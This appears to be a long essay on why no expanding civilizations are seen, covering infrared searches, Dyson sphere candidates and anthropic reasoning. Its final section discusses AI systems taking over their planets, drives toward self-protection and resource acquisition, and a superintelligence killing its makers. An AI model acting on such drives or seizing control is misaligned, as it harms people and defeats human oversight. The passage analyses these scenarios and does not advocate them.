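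Braking would make a probe brighter, but still too faint to detect. A one-kilogram probe that slowed from 0.99c over a year would release an average of about 17 billion watts, roughly the output of seventeen large power stations. The launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to reach every galaxy would use at most several hours of one star's energy output, so the launchers need not outshine their own star. A laser launcher might be an exception, because any light that missed the craft would continue towards its destination. Observers there might detect the beam, but only while it was on and pointed at them.

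So a distant observer would probably have to wait for the machines to alter stars or galaxies.

### Searches for altered galaxies

The G-HAT team looked for waste heat in about 100,000 galaxies that WISE shows as more than points. For *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015), they started with 202,851 extended sources in the 12-micrometre data, away from the plane of the Milky Way. They removed camera artefacts, stars and nearby clouds, partly by inspecting about 76,000 images by eye, and catalogued the 563 reddest objects.

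They then fitted each object as an old, dust-free galaxy plus waste heat. This treats all dust as machinery, so it tends to overstate how much energy a civilization could be using. No galaxy had a fitted waste-heat share above 85%, and only 50 were above 50%. Griffith and colleagues presumed that these 50 were natural galaxies forming stars extraordinarily fast. They also listed about 90 poorly studied sources with a share above 25%, and five spiral galaxies with unusual colours that dust might explain.

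This is strong evidence that no nearby galaxy contains machines that use almost all its starlight and radiate the energy at ordinary temperatures. It is much weaker evidence against machines that use a quarter of the starlight, because their galaxy could look like a dusty spiral. Astronomers would need measurements at more wavelengths to distinguish the two.

Astronomers can also search for missing starlight. Spiral galaxies that rotate faster are usually brighter, a pattern called the Tully–Fisher relation, so a galaxy much dimmer than its rotation implies might have machines blocking its starlight. In 1999, James Annis searched 57 spiral and 106 elliptical galaxies for missing starlight and found none that had lost more than 75% of its light. Wright and colleagues pointed out that his method needed enough visible light to measure the rotation, so his sample excluded the darkest galaxies.

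Griffith and colleagues also used radio surveys to check for such dark galaxies. Hydrogen gas gives off radio waves even where no starlight is visible, so a radio survey can find a galaxy that machines have hidden. The team compared 1,732 sources from two hydrogen surveys with the WISE images. None was bright in infrared with little or no visible light, as a galaxy full of warm machines would be.

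Colder machines would escape both G-HAT and the hydrogen check. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, argued that a civilization might enclose its galaxy in a screen of artificial dust, with each grain acting as a tiny antenna. (A Type III society uses the energy of a whole galaxy.) The screen would have such a large area that it would be only about one kelvin warmer than the 2.7-kelvin microwave background. It would be invisible to WISE but bright at wavelengths near a millimetre.

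One reason Lacki considered screens was the amount of material that habitats would need. Red giants produce much of a galaxy's light and are typically several hundred times as luminous as the Sun. A shell of habitats around one, with walls as heavy as a building's, could need as much material as the star contains. Machines that needed only energy could instead use thin panels, which would not have to stay at a temperature suitable for life.

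The Planck satellite had already mapped the sky at suitable wavelengths. Lacki examined its catalogue of compact sources at 100 gigahertz and found none with the expected spectrum. This ruled out completely enclosed Milky Way-like galaxies within about 2.3 billion light-years, a volume containing three million galaxies, and enclosed clusters of galaxies to a redshift of about 1, or roughly 11 billion light-years. He estimated that a more detailed search of the same catalogue could cover 30 million galaxies.

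These results don't cover machines at 15 to 50 kelvin, which would radiate mostly at wavelengths between about 60 and 200 micrometres, well beyond the WISE bands. Even a telescope that worked at those wavelengths would have trouble distinguishing the machines from natural dust in galaxies, which has similar temperatures. Wright and colleagues thought machines this cold were unlikely because of the area they need, but Lacki's thin screens weaken that argument.

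### Candidates in the Milky Way

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for partial Dyson spheres, structures that capture some of a star's light. In the project's second paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 300 parsecs (980 light-years). They combined visible and near-infrared measurements with WISE data to look for stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres. They excluded stars that showed signs of being young, because young stars often have dust around them, which can also cause this extra brightness.

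The seven remaining candidates were all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Their infrared light was consistent with structures at 100 to 275 kelvin that captured 7% to 17% of the starlight. Natural discs of debris can give off similar heat, but astronomers had never seen discs quite like this around older red dwarfs.

The heat could also have come from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 arcseconds at wavelengths of 12 micrometres, and within 12 arcseconds at 22. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources near three of the seven stars, labelled A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves for long, but galaxies with active black holes often do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos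 Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) confirmed that the source near G is a background galaxy of this kind, about five arcseconds from the star.

The newest results come from the third *Project Hephaistos* paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, July 2026), which examined the seven stars and three similar ones. Apart from their infrared light, these looked like ordinary red dwarfs. The data did not clearly explain the extra heat, but images from the James Webb Space Telescope did for two of the stars.

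In the fourth paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used that telescope to observe candidates D and E, and found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. Each star is brighter than its galaxy at 5.6 micrometres, but at 10 and 15 micrometres most of the light comes from the galaxy. The galaxy behind D probably contains a black hole surrounded by hot dust, and the one behind E is forming stars rapidly. These galaxies can explain the apparent heat of both stars without a Dyson sphere.

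For the other candidates, the evidence comes mainly from older images. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared the position of each star with the centre of its infrared light. They found strong evidence of background galaxies at B and C, suggestive evidence at A, and marginal evidence at F, H and J. Candidate I showed no obvious contamination, but this is only weak evidence that it is a Dyson sphere, because older images had shown none at D either, and the Webb telescope found a galaxy there. Ren and colleagues also cite an estimate that dusty galaxies of this type are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven original candidates.

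Even a perfect search of these stars would provide little evidence about an approaching expansion. A front 980 light-years away would give us only about 8,800 years of warning even at 0.1c, and we could detect it within the search volume only if we were living in that short interval. Project Hephaistos is better suited to finding civilizations that built around a few stars and then stopped, or that left many stars alone.

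### How many expansions would these searches have caught?

The galaxy searches covered a small fraction of the volume in which most of the visible expansions would have begun, which extends out to eight billion light-years. At the average density that Armstrong and Sandberg used, 100,000 galaxies would fill a sphere about 400 million light-years in radius, or 1/8,000 of that volume. Lacki's search for single galaxies reached about 2% of it.

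The searches would do better than these fractions suggest, because an expansion can start far away and grow into the searched region. In his 2017 estimates of visible civilizations, Olson found that such expansions account for most of the likely detections in a search of limited range. He therefore expected astronomers to find groups of altered galaxies before isolated ones.

His model can also give a rough estimate of the share of expansions each search would catch. An expansion counts as caught if its visible part comes within the search distance, even if its origin is farther away. The next table assumes that expansions start at the changing rate described earlier, that altered galaxies are visible immediately, and that the search recognizes every one in range. "Chance of finding none" is for a universe at Olson's upper limit, with 63% occupied.

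| | 0.1c | 0.5c | 0.9c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visible expansions caught within 0.4 billion light-years (G-HAT) | 0.4% | 4% | 7% | 8% |
| Chance of finding none | 1% | 77% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Share caught within 2.3 billion light-years (Lacki) | 15% | 30% | 41% | 43% |
| Chance of finding none | practically zero | 13% | 86% | 99% |

A search would catch a larger share of visible fast expansions than of slow ones, because when we can see a fast expansion at all, its near edge has usually come a long way towards us. But far fewer fast expansions are visible, so a search is still much more likely to find nothing.

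If machines spread at 0.1c and use nearly all the starlight, G-HAT's result is good evidence against a universe already more than half full of them. At 0.5c, it is weak evidence. At 0.9c or above, both searches would probably have found nothing whether the universe was crowded or empty.

The share of expansions that G-HAT would detect at each speed is uncertain even within the model. Lacki's count of three million galaxies implies a lower density than Armstrong and Sandberg's. At that density, G-HAT's sample would reach about 700 million light-years, and the survey would detect roughly two to three times as many expansions. But a long visibility lag would hide many of the fastest expansions, and machines that used only part of the starlight might go unnoticed at any speed.

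Lacki concluded that galaxy-spanning societies are so rare that they "basically do not exist within the observable Universe". Three million empty galaxies would be strong evidence for this if each galaxy were occupied or empty independently of the others. But if civilizations spread between galaxies, neighbouring galaxies would tend to be occupied or empty together, which makes the evidence much weaker. A sphere of three million galaxies could be empty even if most of the universe were occupied.

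His result for clusters reaches much farther. An expansion that occupied a region hundreds of millions of light-years across would take over many clusters. His search would have detected most of the large expansions in view if machines always enclosed whole clusters in cold screens, but it would have missed them all if they built warm collectors around individual stars. The share of expansions detected so far could therefore be anywhere from almost none to most, depending on what the machines build. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Toby Ord's study of what a sky survey could teach us, leaves this share open.

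A search for altered regions could narrow the range. G-HAT and the earlier searches looked for unusual galaxies one at a time, so they could easily have missed a region where every galaxy was slightly too red or too dim. Astronomers could instead compare the average colour and brightness of galaxies of the same type and distance in different parts of the sky. Averaging over thousands of galaxies might reveal differences too small to be meaningful in a single one.

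Olson suggested that such a search could use narrow but very deep surveys in different directions, without examining the whole sky in detail. These could pass through a large occupied region and detect a few of its galaxies. At the upper limit on the rate of expansions, about one random line of sight in eight would meet altered galaxies if expansions moved at 0.5c, but only about one in 360 would if they moved at 0.9c.

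Olson also expected the technology that lets a civilization expand quickly to make its galaxies look more artificial. We would probably have no fast expansions in view, though, and the galaxies of slow ones, which should be nearer and more numerous, might be hard to tell from natural galaxies.

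## Is an empty sky evidence, if observers arise only where no expansion has arrived?

No expansion has reached us, and astronomers have seen none on its way. Critics of the observability argument try to explain only the empty sky, and set aside the absence of machines here because observers like us couldn't live in a place that machines had already taken over. How far a near-light speed explains the empty sky depends on whether the critics are right to set that absence aside.

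### Why speed cancels out

In Olson's population model, with expansion speed v and an expected N expansions begun in our past light cone, the two facts have these probabilities:

- Chance that none has reached us: exp(−Nv³)
- Chance that none is in view: exp(−N(1 − v³))

Expansions start independently in the model, so the chance of both is the product:

exp(−Nv³) × exp(−N(1 − v³)) = exp(−N)

This result is derived from Olson's published formulas and does not depend on the expansion speed. Any expansion that started in our past light cone must by now have either reached us or become visible. At a higher speed, some expansions that would otherwise only be visible would have reached us, but we can be unreached and see none only if none started there. The next table shows this for N = 3.

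| Expansion speed | None has reached us | None is in view | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 99.7% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5c | 69% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.9c | 11% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.99c | 5% | 91% | 5% |

At 0.99c, observers whom no machines have reached have a 91 percent chance of seeing an empty sky, so the critics are right that such observers should expect one. But the chance that no machines have reached them is only 5 percent. Near-light speed therefore explains the empty sky only if we don't count our own existence as evidence. If we do, our situation is just as surprising at 0.99c as at 0.1c.

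Real searches are incomplete, and a visibility lag can hide expansions even from a perfect search, but neither problem helps the critics much. If searches would catch a share f of the expansions in view, the combined chance becomes exp(−N(v³ + f(1 − v³))). With N = 3 and f = 0.1, this is 74 percent at 0.1c but only 5 percent at 0.99c. Poor telescopes can miss slow expansions that are still far away, but search quality hardly changes the result at high speed because most fast expansions should already be here.

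### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence should count as evidence. Nick Bostrom set out the two best-known rules in a 2002 book. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it predicts. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class, so a hypothesis gains credence if it predicts that a large share of that class is in our situation.

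Suppose two theories start with even odds. On the lonely theory, the universe contains one civilization, and its sky is empty. On the crowded theory, the universe contains ten civilizations of that same size. Nine of them can see an expansion, and the tenth has an empty sky. You know that you belong to a civilization, and then you look up and see no expansion.

| Rule | Odds before looking up | Odds after seeing an empty sky |
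|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10 to 1 for crowded | even |
| SSA, class of all civilizations | even | 10 to 1 for lonely |
| SSA, class of civilizations with empty skies | even | even |

SIA favours the crowded theory at first because it has ten times as many observers. Seeing an empty sky cancels that advantage, since each theory has exactly one civilization that sees one. Under SSA with all civilizations in the reference class, an empty sky is certain on the lonely theory and has a one-in-ten chance on the crowded one, so seeing it favours the lonely theory. If the reference class contains only civilizations with empty skies, an empty sky is certain on both theories and isn't evidence for either.

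### The argument from earlier observers

The dispute under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* was largely about this choice, though the participants rarely named the rules. The participant who argued for expansion at near-light speed wanted to "condition on the fact that we are pre-singularity", that is, to take as given that we are a young civilization that no superintelligence has yet overrun. Given that, this participant saw the empty sky as only very weak evidence that expansions are rare.

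In Olson's terms, the defender kept exp(−N(1 − v³)) and dropped exp(−Nv³). If N is 10 and expansions move at 0.99c, 74 percent of observers whom machines haven't reached would see nothing, as the defender expected. But machines would have reached all but about one place in 16,000.

A critic answered that colonization of our planet would have prevented our observations as surely as a visible wave of machines would, which amounts to keeping both factors. The critic added that if expansions were common and fast, most civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than ours. On this view, near-light speed doesn't help explain our empty sky, whether we count the observers who see what we see, as under SIA, or consider their share of all observers, as under SSA.

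Under SIA, the critic is right. If the fraction of civilizations that expand stays the same, raising N from 1 to 10 means ten times as many civilizations, which multiplies the hypothesis's weight by ten. But the chance that a place like ours has no machines and an empty sky falls by a factor of about 8,000, so the hypothesis becomes about 800 times less likely, whatever the expansion speed. Raising N from 0.1 to 1 instead makes it about four times as likely. With a perfect search, SIA therefore favours an N of about one, and the empty sky is strong evidence against much larger values.

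Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only civilizations at our stage that live today in unoccupied places, the defender is right. If it contains civilizations at our stage from every period, the date at which we exist becomes evidence. Olson used that date to put a limit on the estimated rate of expansions.

A still wider class includes the members of expanding civilizations, who could vastly outnumber everyone else. One participant asked why we don't live in such a civilization if they have produced so many observers. There is nothing to explain if the machines are not observers. The defender recognized both difficulties and predicted that, if life is common, most young civilizations would be early and most civilizations would not be young. The defender was therefore puzzled that we seem to be both young and late, but wondered whether we really are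 late.

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) considered the idea that gamma-ray bursts held back life until recently. If they did, most civilizations with empty skies would live around now, and the critic's point would be much weaker. Finnveden doubted that conditions could have changed quickly enough across so many different galaxies. But he guessed that SIA would raise the odds of the gamma-ray burst theory by a factor of ten to a hundred if nearly all space went to civilizations that arose within about two billion years around the present.

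Civilizations that would have arisen after us also matter, because in the grabby aliens model expansions prevent them from arising. Even with the same reference class, common expansions can make us look late or explain why we are early, depending on when most civilizations would otherwise have arisen.

### How SIA changes estimates of speed

Olson first applied SIA to his model in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, after the philosopher Toby Ord asked how it would change Olson's earlier conclusions. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), Olson and Ord then used SIA to estimate how fast civilizations can expand and how likely a civilization like ours is to expand.

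They split N into three parts. Civilizations at our stage appear at a rate γ, a fraction q of them go on to expand, and s is a fixed number that describes the size and history of our past light cone. N is then γqs. Under SIA, each combination of γ, q and v gains weight in proportion to the number of civilizations that appear at our date in unoccupied space:

γ × exp(−γqv³s)

Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord gave each order of magnitude the same prior probability. This makes the prior density proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up what remains over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s). If P(q) and P(v) are someone's credences beforehand, SIA changes them as follows, with each result rescaled to add up to 1:

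P(q) → P(q)/q

P(v) → P(v)/v³

SIA lowers the estimate of expansion speed because slower expansions leave more room for civilizations like ours to appear today. Olson and Ord imagined someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one on the difficulties of very fast space flight and one on the powers of an advanced civilization, and leaves with even odds on 0.1c and 0.9c. SIA changes those odds to 729 to 1 in favor of 0.1c, a probability of 99.9 percent.

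The shift is much weaker among speeds close to that of light, which matter most to the near-light reply. Even odds on 0.99c and 0.999c become about 51 to 49, although the warning time differs tenfold between them. SIA therefore makes near-light speeds unlikely compared with slow ones, but does little to determine how close to light speed a fast expansion would be.

The result also depends on how uncertain we are about γ. Olson and Ord's approximation works if γ could plausibly be far below 0.001, or far above 10,000, appearances per billion years in a cube a billion light-years on each side, and they considered both plausible. If we knew that γ was very low, we would expect plenty of unoccupied space at any expansion speed, and SIA would give us almost no reason to prefer slow expansions.

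### What a search that finds nothing would change

The self-indication assumption (SIA) raises credence that expansions are both slow and frequent, in which case we should see many of them. Under Olson and Ord's assumptions, the chance that a perfect survey finds none is v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is 0.1 percent at 0.1c, 12.5 percent at 0.5c and 73 percent at 0.9c.

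Multiplying by this v³ exactly cancels SIA's division by v³. A perfect survey that found nothing would therefore return our credence in each speed to what it was before we applied SIA. The cancellation has the same source as exp(−N), which is that speed makes no difference once we count both that no machines are here and that none are in view.

For a survey that would catch a share f of the visible expansions, the revised credence is proportional to

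P(v)/(v³ + f(1 − v³))

The table starts from even odds. With f = 0.1, the denominator is about 0.10 at 0.1c and 0.76 at 0.9c, so the odds are about 7.5 to 1 in favor of the slower speed. With f = 0.5, the denominators are 0.50 and 0.86, and the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1.

| Share of visible expansions the survey would catch | Credence in 0.1c | Credence in 0.9c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
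| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Olson and Ord left open what share of expansions present data would have revealed. With a rough estimate of G-HAT's coverage at each speed, someone who accepts SIA and started with even odds should still give slow expansion (0.1c) a credence of about 99 percent. With a rough estimate for Lacki's search, the credence would be about 85 percent, but only if machines build the cold screens he looked for.

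If a survey did find an expansion, astronomers could work out its speed from its shape, and the formula would no longer be needed.

### A lower chance of expanding, and a proposed test

Dividing P(q) by q makes expansion look less likely for any civilization at our stage. Someone who thought it equally likely that one civilization in ten expands or that one in a hundred does should, under SIA, favour one in a hundred by 10 to 1. This is because more civilizations can reach our stage when fewer of them expand and fill the space where others could arise. Olson and Ord note that Grace had drawn a similar conclusion from SIA using a different model.

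A low q need not mean disaster, because civilizations might choose not to expand. But Olson and Ord showed that we can't attribute the whole change to choice. Suppose that q is the chance of surviving long enough to expand, multiplied by the chance of expanding after surviving. If our estimates of the two chances are independent, under SIA we divide our credence in each possible value of either chance by that value, so we should lower our estimates of both. The same holds for any number of independent obstacles that every civilization must pass.

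Finding nothing in a survey leaves the division by q in place, however much of the sky the survey covers. Successfully starting our own expansion would cancel the division, because the chance of reaching that point is q. Olson and Ord pointed out that this would come too late to guide us.

They proposed a way to test the reasoning sooner. The same argument lowers the estimates of both speed and survival, so evidence that high speeds are practical would also count against the pessimism about survival. Their example was Breakthrough Starshot, which aims for 0.2c. If SIA is right, they expected the project to meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties, which would be a sign that 0.2c is already close to the practical limit for long missions. If much higher speeds began to look practical, something would be wrong with the model or with their use of SIA.

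This would be a weak test. A gram-scale probe that flew past Alpha Centauri would not have to brake, copy itself or survive millions of light-years of travel, so we would learn little from its success about how fast an expansion can go. We would learn little from its failure either, because many engineers would expect serious difficulties even without any argument about observers. Also, if a near-perfect survey of the sky found nothing, SIA would no longer predict low speeds, so fast spacecraft would not count against it.

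### Finnveden's estimate of how full the universe is

Finnveden asked how much of the universe other civilizations will have taken by the time we could reach it. As a simple example, he supposed that one in 10^10 of the roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe produced a civilization. There would then be about 10^12 civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. The absence of machines here rules out that rate, but not one star in 10^20 or one in 10^30. SIA favours one in 10^20 over one in 10^30 by a factor of 10^10, because the higher rate predicts 10^10 times as many copies of our civilization.

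His full calculation used probes that travel at 0.8c and regain their launch speed along the way. He estimated that expansions from about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets could have reached us by now if civilizations had arisen on them in time. He started from a deliberately pessimistic prior for life, with a median of one origin of life per 10^100 planets. SIA still raised the estimate to the limit set by the absence of machines here, and the median result was that one planet in about 2.6 × 10^16 produces an expansion.

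Multiplying that rate by the number of planets gives about 0.7 expected arrivals here, so in Olson's terms about half the universe would already be occupied. The most favoured single rate corresponds to about 62 percent, close to Olson's and Kipping's figures of 63 percent. The three figures agree for the same mathematical reason, so they are not independent evidence.

Finnveden then simulated how civilizations spread. On average, other civilizations had already taken 95 percent of the space we could ever reach by the time our probes arrived. Of the remaining 5 percent, others would eventually have reached about two-thirds without us.

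Speed cancels out of this calculation too, but for a different reason. Finnveden relied on the absence of machines here, not on the empty sky. If expansions were ten times faster, their absence here would imply that they were a thousand times rarer, but each would fill a thousand times the volume, so the occupied share would stay the same. Allowing for expansions being visible from afar didn't noticeably change his results at 0.8c or above, but at 0.5c others would eventually have reached only 56 percent of the space we reached first.

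His 95 percent figure excludes cases in which fewer than one civilization in 10,000 expands. He left them out for practical reasons, because humans would then be very unlikely to affect the distant future. He acknowledged that SIA favours these cases. The figure therefore assumes that expansion between galaxies is reasonably common among civilizations that reach our stage, and it doesn't measure how likely that is.

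### Cook's comparison of the two rules

Tristan Cook made the comparison directly in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He put prior probabilities on eight unknowns, including the number of hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, what fraction of civilizations expand and how fast they expand. He then updated on the date at which we exist, the age of our planet and the absence of visible expansions. The next table shows the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe, for three sets of priors that differ in how easily life arises.

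| Rule | Life arises easily | Middle case | Life arises with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice of anthropic rule matters far more than the choice of priors. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Cook was almost certain that we would meet other expanding civilizations if we expanded, whereas under either version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we are probably alone.

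The two versions of SSA give different results for speed. Cook found that the update favours the lowest speeds if members of expanding civilizations count as observers, because fast expansions create many more observers who are not like us. Under this version, near-light speed is a poor explanation for the empty sky. But Cook didn't find this version very informative, because he expected expanding civilizations to simulate observers like us, who would also belong to the reference class.

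Both SSA results also depend on whether planets of small, long-lived stars, such as red dwarfs, can support advanced life. In a run with broader priors, Cook required the longest-lived habitable planets to last at least 30 billion years. Under SSA with civilizations that have not expanded as the reference class, the credence that we are alone was 59 percent. It was 40 percent when he used only the fact that no machines are here, without assuming that we would see them coming. Astronomers may be able to settle whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable.

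### Objections to SIA

The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA) is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. Physicists plan an experiment to decide between two theories, and a philosopher tells them not to bother, because one theory predicts a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd, but it follows from SIA.

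*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the same reasoning to panspermia, the idea that life can travel between stars. A universe where this happens might have a billion times as many civilizations, so under SIA we probably live in such a universe, even if life almost never starts from scratch. Our galaxy should then contain many planets with life, which makes the empty sky harder to explain. Olson and Ord's v³ result has a similar weakness, since it turns even odds about engineering into near-certainty without new engineering evidence.

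A commenter on Finnveden's post compared a theory on which Earth is certain to have life and no other planet does with one on which every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because that theory predicts more observers exactly like us. Such finely tuned theories start with very low credence, but SIA doesn't penalize them for predicting that the rest of the universe is dead.

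Simulations complicate the question further. A participant in the LessWrong thread supposed a one-in-a-million chance that simulated people in our situation outnumber real ones by a billion to one. Under SIA, multiplying that chance by that ratio gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that we are simulated. Our empty sky might then be part of the simulation, in which case it would be weak evidence about expansions outside it.

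Kipping argued instead that if expansions that remove observers never happen, SIA predicts a universe crowded with civilizations, which appears to conflict with the silence we observe. He suggested that supporters of SIA therefore need something that suppresses observers, which gives his "infections" some tacit support. But he also noted that astronomers have searched only a small part of the space of possible signals. Their results so far would also fit a universe with many civilizations that stay home and send few signals, or SIA being wrong.

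*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) modifies an earlier rule that, like SIA, tends to inflate the estimated population of the universe. The modified rule removes this tendency by treating our memories as a single draw from all the sets of memories in the universe. If we adopted a rule of this kind instead, we would need to rederive the v³ penalty on fast expansions.

Infinite universes are a problem for both SIA and SSA. If space is infinite, every theory that allows life predicts infinitely many observers in our situation, so comparing the number of observers under each theory no longer has a clear meaning. Finnveden and Cook avoided this problem by working with a very large but finite region. Finnveden applied the same conclusions to the infinite case and hoped that future philosophers would find a more rigorous justification.

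## Would an AI that took over its planet expand, and would it do so visibly?

The estimates so far assume that some civilizations expand. How many do depends partly on what an AI does after taking over its planet. It might stay there, die out soon after its makers, or spread without being noticed. Writers on the Fermi question have offered each of these as a reason we see no sign of other civilizations.

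If civilizations are common, any explanation for why we see no expansion has to apply to nearly all of them. Suppose a million have arisen in our past light cone, each with the same small, independent chance, x, of starting a visible expansion. The chance that none has done so is about exp(−1,000,000x), which reaches one half only when x is as low as 1 in 1.4 million. Even if 99 percent stayed quiet, 10,000 would still expand visibly. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, makes the same point about self-destruction, that a rate of 99 percent would do little to explain the silence.

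The requirement is strict inside the Milky Way, because an expansion that began 100 million years ago would have crossed the whole galaxy by now at any speed above 0.001c. It is looser for distant galaxies, where astronomers could still be missing expansions.

The calculation assumes that civilizations are independent of one another. A common cause could keep them all quiet, so it matters whether an explanation for their silence includes such a cause.

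### Why most goals would favour expansion

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". An AI need not value matter or energy for its own sake to seek more of it. An AI that wants to prove theorems could use another star to power more computers, and one that wants paperclips could use the metal from another planet.

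In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković built on a similar argument that Bostrom made in 2012. They reasoned that a goal must attach value either to states of the world or to actions. Producing more of a valued state, such as happiness or knowledge, takes resources, and so do actions, at least those with noticeable effects. Nearly every goal therefore benefits from more resources. They allowed a partial exception for a civilization that values only what all its parts can share. It would gain much less from settling beyond its own supercluster of galaxies, because cosmic expansion will eventually cut off communication with anything farther away.

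Starting to expand takes little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, puts the energy of a ten-kilogram probe at 0.01c at 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about as much as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. If the probe can copy itself, a single launch is enough. For an AI to stay at home, it and every part of it that could act alone must refrain from launching for billions of years.

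### Goals that an AI could finish

An AI whose goal has an end point might not need to expand to other stars. In the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one commenter imagined an AI told to keep the people of Earth as happy as possible until the Sun died. It might stimulate everyone's brain to produce constant pleasure, work out how to blow up the Sun, and then shut itself down.

Another participant answered that even this AI would expand if it was trying to maximize its probability of success and could send probes using few resources. Its attempt on the Sun might have failed, or aliens might restore the Sun, and machines elsewhere could make sure the job stayed done. Even with a bounded goal, the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. If it were 99.9999 percent sure, probes that halved the remaining doubt would improve its chances by only one in two million,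 but that would still be a reason to send them if it had no other use for the energy.

The answer in the thread was that some goals would leave an AI with nothing to protect by expanding. For example, an AI whose goal requires living humans but forbids it to create any would have no reason to do anything more once everyone was dead. Other goals conflict with expansion itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. An AI that stopped working once success was likely enough would probably not expand either.

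So the insurance argument doesn't apply to every bounded goal, and some AIs could take over a planet and stop there. But these examples give no reason to think that all AIs would. One participant thought that an AI which left the stars alone would probably be somebody's failed attempt at a friendly one, because its designers would have had to deliberately penalize it for pursuing resources. The reader who first raised the idea of modest goals also recognized that, with many civilizations, some AI would have a goal without limits, and we would expect to see it.

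### An AI that perishes with its makers

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposed that AI ends civilizations before they can settle other worlds. He argued that AI advances much faster than space travel because computing has few physical constraints, while settling another planet may take many decades or centuries. A civilization would therefore face its most dangerous technology while still living on one planet. From this he estimated that civilizations emit radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years.

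Garrett put this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions to estimate how many civilizations are detectable at one time. The better-known astronomical factors come to about 0.1 per year. For the biological and technological factors he used another 0.1, which he described as highly optimistic. The number of civilizations transmitting in the Milky Way is then

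N ≈ 0.01 × L

With L between 100 and 200 years, N is one or two, so it is no surprise that radio searches have found nobody.

A rate of 0.01 per year means one new civilization per century, or 50 million over the past five billion years if the rate was constant. Their radio signals would fade after a century or two, but a surviving AI could keep spreading for as long as it lasted. If only one civilization in a million left such an AI behind, about 50 expansions would have started in our galaxy.

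Whether the AI perishes depends on how the civilization ends. In one of Garrett's scenarios, rival groups weaponize AI before it can survive without them, and its rapid decisions escalate a conflict into nuclear war. The war would destroy both the AI and its makers. In another, a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. It would then be free to expand. Garrett wrote that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy.

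His conclusion nevertheless refers to the demise of both the biological and the machine civilization. The makers' deaths alone would account for the missing radio signals, but explaining the absence of machines requires the AI to die too, and he gives no reason why a superintelligence that had outlived its makers would die. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this objection, and a commenter there asked what would happen to the galaxy if just one such AI survived.

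A commenter on another forum post suggested, as pure speculation, that an AI might learn enough from its makers to destroy them but then be destroyed by its own mistake in an unfamiliar situation before it could spread. This could happen to some AIs, but at Garrett's rate it would have to happen to nearly all of 50 million.

### Machines with no drive to spread

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio wrote in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that they expect biological intelligence to be a brief phase that gives way to machines, which could last for billions of years. Natural selection has rewarded living things that outcompete others. If machines develop by design instead, they argued, the machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

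This shows that a long-lived machine civilization could exist without expanding, but not that most would stay where they are. Rees and Livio also concluded that we will be unable to understand such beings' motives. If they are right, we can't be confident that nearly all of them lack a motive to spread.

Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, replied in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post, that self-copying machines would evolve, because selection needs only variation, inheritance and non-random survival. Even an AI that tried to keep all its copies identical would struggle to do so over interstellar distances. Each copy would have to adapt to local materials and energy, and news of its changes could travel no faster than light. The copies would drift apart, and those that spread best would become the most common.

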